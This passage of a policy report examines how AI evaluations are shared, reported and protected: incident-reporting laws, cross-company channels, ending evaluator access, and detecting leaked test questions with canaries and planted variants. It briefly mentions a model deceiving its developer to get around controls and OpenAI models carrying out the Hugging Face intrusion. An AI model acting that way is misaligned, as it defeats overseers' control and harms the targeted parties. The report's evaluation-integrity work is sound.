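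In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate and had flagged no harmless prompts. The test included too few prompts to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or more. At 1%, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 10,000 false alarms. Once the classifier was in use, Anthropic found that it sometimes flagged harmless conversations about the news.

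The arrangement protects the government's secrets well, but outsiders have to trust the result because they cannot see whether the list covers the most important dangers or what the cleared testers asked. The arrangement also requires the developer to place a working model in a facility that the government controls, which the developer in the running example refuses to do with its weights. If it agreed, and the government institute's 100 questions were classified, the institute could run them itself and release only whether the model passed a threshold.

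The June executive order calls for a classified process to identify and assess advanced models. This could extend the approach beyond one company and one subject, but the government will still have to decide how much of each result to share with a developer.

### Legal duties to report

Companies can share early and uncertain information through voluntary channels, but they can also stay silent. A law can require reports, but it has to define what companies must report. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

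| | EU AI Act | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, request only what they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law |
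| What the public learns | The Act requires no regular summary of these reports | An anonymised summary every year from 2027 |

The definitions leave large gaps. SB 53 covers stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers physical injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU's Code is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. Neither clearly requires reporting a jailbreak that a red team has found but nobody has used. The attack in the running example could therefore legally stay secret until someone used it to cause harm.

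Under the laws, information also goes in only one direction, from developers to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, which typically goes from industry to an authority after the event, from incident response, which involves several parties in real time. A rival with the same weakness learns about it only if the authority passes on a warning. California's emergency office may share reports with the federal government, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

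SB 53 keeps companies' reports out of public records but does not bar the state from using them against the company. The 2015 cybersecurity law also limits how regulators may use what companies volunteer. A similar limit for AI might encourage more candid reports, but it would also make it harder to punish a company for the conduct it reported. A reasonable compromise would protect prompt reports of flaws and near misses while leaving the authorities free to act on serious harm.

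Congress has not passed a national rule. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would require incident reports and independent reviews, and its Democratic co-author is working on a version with broader reporting duties (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 12 November, a federal task force discussed how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted nothing (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

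### What crosses borders

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government testing bodies in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly share methods. Its *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators on choosing existing tests, bringing out a model's full ability and checking automatic grading against human judgement. It leaves out red-team tests and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. Members have also run joint exercises in which several countries gave the same model the same tasks in different languages, to find out how much the results depended on the testers.

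This work matters for exchanging findings because a Japanese institute can use a British result only if it knows how the British institute measured it. It also avoids most of the difficulties described above, since methods for writing good test questions are rarely secret. There is no public evidence that the Network passes private test questions, unreleased models or working attacks between its members. Pairs of governments with older security agreements are more likely to exchange such material directly.

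### Speed, coverage and fixes

The public record allows only a rough comparison.

| Channel | Speed | Coverage | Fixes made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No figures | Six US developers | A general claim, with no examples |
| Tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Weeks from testing to publication | Public models of two developers | None clearly due to the tests |
| CAISI | One business day to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Agreements with five developers | Two flaws in one product |
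| Gold Eagle | No figures | Software flaws; developers unnamed | No examples |
| EU and California reports | Legal deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days | Serious incidents only | No examples |
| International Network | Not designed for urgent warnings | Ten members | Not its purpose |

No single channel connects all the leading US developers. Five companies have agreements with CAISI, including xAI, which does not belong to the Forum. Amazon and Meta are Forum members but have no CAISI agreement.

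The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of the year, gives one outside measure of how quickly findings pass between companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had done it. Neither company has said that a standing channel carried a warning in those five days. Hugging Face was not a member of the Forum, the main channel between developers.

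A confidential channel that works well may leave few public traces, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that the Forum or CAISI achieves little. But both could publish more without revealing secrets. Anthropic already publishes running totals of the software flaws its models find. The Forum could similarly publish how many reports its members exchange, how many led to a change, and the median time until a fix.

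## Ending access and checking for leaks

When an evaluation ends, the evaluator may still have working passwords, saved transcripts and staff who remember what they saw. The developer may still have the evaluator's questions in its server logs. Either side can cut off the access it granted, but neither can search everything the other has kept. Both sides therefore need a closing procedure for what they control, and tests that may reveal a leak later.

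### Closing down access

The contract should set out the steps before the work begins, because both sides have less reason to cooperate once they have the result.

1. Credentials expire on the agreed date, and the developer tries each one to confirm that it no longer works.
2. The developer searches for accounts, keys and programs that the evaluator's staff created during the work.
3. Each side returns or destroys the other's data, including backups.
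4. Both review the logs for unusual exports or logins before deleting any of them.
5. Both sign a list of what each side keeps, for what purpose and until when.

The second step matters because a tester's password may expire while a program the tester installed still has its own key. Hurel and colleagues consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Files can also remain outside the developer's systems. Hurel and colleagues cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

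Logs help trace a leak that surfaces a year later, but they also contain secrets that could leak. A reasonable compromise is to keep the times, accounts and data volumes and delete the text. The signed list in the running example could look like this.

| Item | Developer | Evaluator or red team |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keeps | Never had them |
| Questions and answer key | Never had them | Evaluator keeps |
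| Test transcript | Never had it | Never had it; the enclave deleted it |
| Score, approvals and attestation report | Keeps | Evaluator keeps |
| Connection records without text | Keeps for two years | Evaluator keeps a copy for two years |
| Red team's attack | Keeps as a private test | Red team deletes it once the fixes have held |

The contract also needs a duty to report breaches, because laws such as California's SB 53 do not cover many of them. The deadline should run from when a party first suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks. The notice should list which items may have leaked, when, and who may have them, and both sides should then stop deleting logs. The duty must continue after the contract ends, because a developer that finds the evaluator's questions in its training data two years later is probably the only one who knows.

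### What proof of deletion can show

The usual proof is a certificate in which a manager states that the company has destroyed the data. It gives the other side someone to hold responsible if the statement is false, but it contains no technical evidence.

A test can show that one disk no longer holds a file, but not whether another disk has a copy. The owner of the data fills the disk with random numbers, then asks for a hash of the disk's entire contents combined with a new random number. A correct hash means the disk has no room for the old file, unless the computer fetched the random numbers from somewhere else.

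Destroying an encryption key is more practical when there are many backups, because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. But it does not affect copies already decrypted, and the owner has to trust that nobody copied the key. An enclave can reduce the need for that trust if attestation shows that its software never exports the key, though the physical attacks described earlier still apply.

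No method can prove that no other copy exists, or make a tester forget a question. Deleting a file does not remove its contents from a model already trained on it. A developer could truthfully certify that it had deleted the evaluator's questions even if its next model could still reproduce the answers.

A closing procedure can do little once model weights are public, as the LLaMA leak shows. After Meta sent the model to approved researchers in 2023, the weights reached BitTorrent, where people who download a file can pass it on. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. They cite a letter in which two US senators criticised Meta for not restricting access to the model.

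The researchers needed no password to run the files, so Meta had nothing to revoke. Even if every approved researcher had proved that they had deleted their copy, the BitTorrent copies would have remained. Meta could have made a different tiny change to each researcher's copy, which might have identified the source of the leak but would not have reversed it.

### How leaked questions distort a score

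Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of a test's questions by itself, and has memorised the answers to a share *f* that leaked. If the leaked questions are typical of the test, its expected score is:

a + f(1 − a).

In the running example, *a* is 0.6. If 200 of the 1,000 questions leak, the score rises from 600 to 680. If 250 leak, it reaches 700, and the developer can no longer claim that the model would answer fewer than 700 correctly.

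That leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a leak can cause a more harmful error by making the safeguards look better than they are.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by training small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. Scores jumped at about 100 copies, which made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics.

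Ten copies is not a safe limit for a leading model, because larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, and even the largest was tiny by current standards. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, which suggests yes/no answers would be easier to memorise than worked solutions to MATH problems.

Evidence about contamination in released models is less direct. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models using two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K. Each set has a training part, which developers may use, and a test part. They had ChatGPT reword the problems, then measured how much better each model predicted the original wording than the new one. A larger advantage on the training part than on the test part suggested that the model had trained on the training part.

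Xu and colleagues found that about half the models they studied may have been trained on benchmarks' training problems, a practice they accept but want developers to disclose. Trask and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of "benchmark data leakage", which readers could take to mean that test questions had leaked. The evidence about test problems was narrower. For example, Qwen-1.8B, a small model, correctly continued 25 MATH test problems at every point Xu and colleagues sampled. The models are now old, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is today.

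A developer can also inflate a score without seeing any questions in advance, by testing many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To show how chance helps, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so luck alone can explain the gap, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from it. In the running example, the best of 27 equally good versions, each tested once, would score about 631 on average instead of 600.

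Private testing also gives developers the users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers recommend publishing every submitted score and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. An evaluation contract can similarly require a record of every version tested.

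### Looking for leaked questions in a model

Evaluators have four main ways to check whether a model has trained on their material.

| Method | Access needed | Possible cause of a false alarm | Leaks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Outputs, or log-probabilities for a more sensitive test | Someone published the string without the questions | Copies without the string |
| Planted variants | Log-probabilities of the question text, or thousands of outputs | Chance, at a rate the evaluator can set | Reworded questions; faint memories |
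| Public against reserved questions | Outputs | The reserved questions are harder | Small leaks; leaks of both sets |
| Completion test | Outputs | The text is easy to guess | Text the model saw only a few times |

A marker string, or canary, is a long random sequence that the evaluator puts in every test file. Honest developers can search for it and remove the files before training. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the string was almost certainly in its training data, because it is too long to guess. An evaluator who can see the model's log-probabilities can also compare the real string with 999 others generated the same way. If the model wasn't trained on the real string, that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. But anyone who copies the questions can leave the string out.

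In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the start of a question and checks whether it continues word for word. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) points out that this requires heavy memorisation, which usually means that the training data contained many copies. The test also gives no statistical measure of how likely a false alarm is, and it can miss a leak. Aquila2 is known to have trained by accident on the whole GSM8K test set, but it wrote "The answer is" where the original solutions had a row of symbols before the answer, so Xu and colleagues' exact-match test failed to recognise the text.

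An evaluator can check for leaks through any ordinary API by comparing a model's scores on public and reserved questions. Suppose the evaluator publishes 500 questions and reserves 500, and the model would answer 60% of each set correctly without a leak. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from chance alone, so a gap of less than 6 points is weak evidence of a leak. At least 15% of the public questions would have to leak to produce a 6-point gap on average. With a reserve as small as FrontierMath's 50 problems, the evaluator could detect only much larger leaks. The evaluator should divide the questions at random before publishing any, because otherwise one set may be easier.

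### A worked test with planted variants

For a planted-variant test, the evaluator writes two equally natural wordings of each question, such as "Does this bacterium form spores?" and "Is this bacterium able to form spores?" The evaluator tosses a coin to choose which one goes into the test and keeps the other secret. Later, the evaluator checks which wording has the higher probability under the suspect model.

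A model that has never seen the test has no information about the coin tosses, so it will favour the used wording about half the time. With 20 questions there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and in 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 1,351 of them the model favours the used wording on at least 17 questions. A model that has never seen the test therefore has a 0.13% chance of scoring 17 or more, so a score of 17 is strong evidence that a model has seen it.

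The coin toss is essential because, if the author chose the wording that sounded better, a model might prefer it for the same reason. *STAMP Your Content* raises a similar objection to tests that compare human-written questions with machine-written versions, because language models tend to favour machine-written text.

The evaluator also has to allow for the number of models it tests. With a threshold of 17 out of 20, testing 50 clean models would produce at least one false alarm about 6% of the time. A positive result does not show who leaked the questions or whether the leak was deliberate. If several organisations need copies, the evaluator can toss new coins for each one and later check whose pattern best matches the model's results.

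The test needs log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Running it on the developer's servers also reveals the secret wordings to the developer, so the evaluator should either run it in an enclave or retire those 20 questions afterward.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, describe a version that needs only the model's outputs. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random and edit the test so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check whether the secret pairs appear unusually often. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the method detected the test in 58 of 60 trials on models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters.

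The random choice of pairs guarantees the false-alarm limit for any model, just as the coin tosses do. However, Huang and colleagues report that the method in *STAMP Your Content*, which compares a released wording with secret rewordings, can wrongly flag uncontaminated models more often than its stated limit allows. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

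### Why a negative result does not prove there was no leak

A short test can easily miss weak memorisation. Suppose a contaminated model favours the used wording 60% of the time. With 20 questions and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the evaluator needs at least 15 matches, which this model would produce only about 13% of the time. With 200 questions, the evaluator would detect the same model about 86% of the time. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) also reports that larger tests gave more confident detection when scores were inflated by the same amount.

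Later training can hide the evidence that a model was trained on test questions while leaving much of the advantage it gained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, contaminated models with test questions and worked answers, then tried ten detection methods. Some worked fairly well at first, but the methods became less reliable after the researchers added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One contaminated model still scored about five percentage points higher than a clean model with the same later training. When the researchers instead contaminated advanced reasoning models in the last stage of training, most methods did little better than guessing.

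Those ten methods test for signs of memorisation in ordinary questions, so the result does not directly show how well planted variants would work. Huang and colleagues' main experiments used fine-tuning without later reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether their signal would remain after reinforcement learning.

Checking whether a model has memorized the test questions will miss some misuse. A developer might use the questions only to choose between finished models, or a thief might save them for a future model. When a check finds no leak, the evaluator should therefore report the smallest leak it could have detected, and keep relying on the controls that prevent leaks.

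### When to retire a test

An evaluator should retire a question set if a breach has exposed the answers, if a leak test is positive and a second test on other questions confirms it, or if repeated scores have used up the set's disclosure budget. It is unwise to wait for proof that a model has memorised the questions, because such proof may never come.

If only some questions have leaked, the evaluator can drop them and recalculate earlier scores from the rest, but this requires the old results for each question. In the running example, the enclave released only a total, so the evaluator cannot remove 100 leaked questions from last year's score. Releasing separate scores for five blocks of 200 questions would let the evaluator drop one block later, but each test would reveal more about the answers.

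Rewording questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it removed the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models. It is less promising for yes/no questions about facts, because a capable model that has learned the fact can answer however the question is worded.

Replacing the whole set makes results harder to compare over time. If last year's model scored 600 on the old set and this year's model scores 580 on the new one, the new questions may be harder or the new model less capable. Writing 3,000 questions at the start and dividing them at random into three sets reduces this problem. Even then, the same model's scores on two sets would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22 questions, so a gap of 20 would be weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

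The evaluator can measure the difference in difficulty by running several older models on both sets. The contract can require the developer to keep those models available. If the old set has already leaked, the evaluator should use only models trained before the leak.

A reserve set is useful only while it stays unused, so the evaluator pays for questions it may not use for years. An evaluator with three sets could use the first for routine tests, keep the second for checking suspicious results and save the third as a replacement. Once it retires an ordinary set, it can publish the questions so that outsiders can judge their quality, but it must either destroy hazardous biology questions or continue to protect them.
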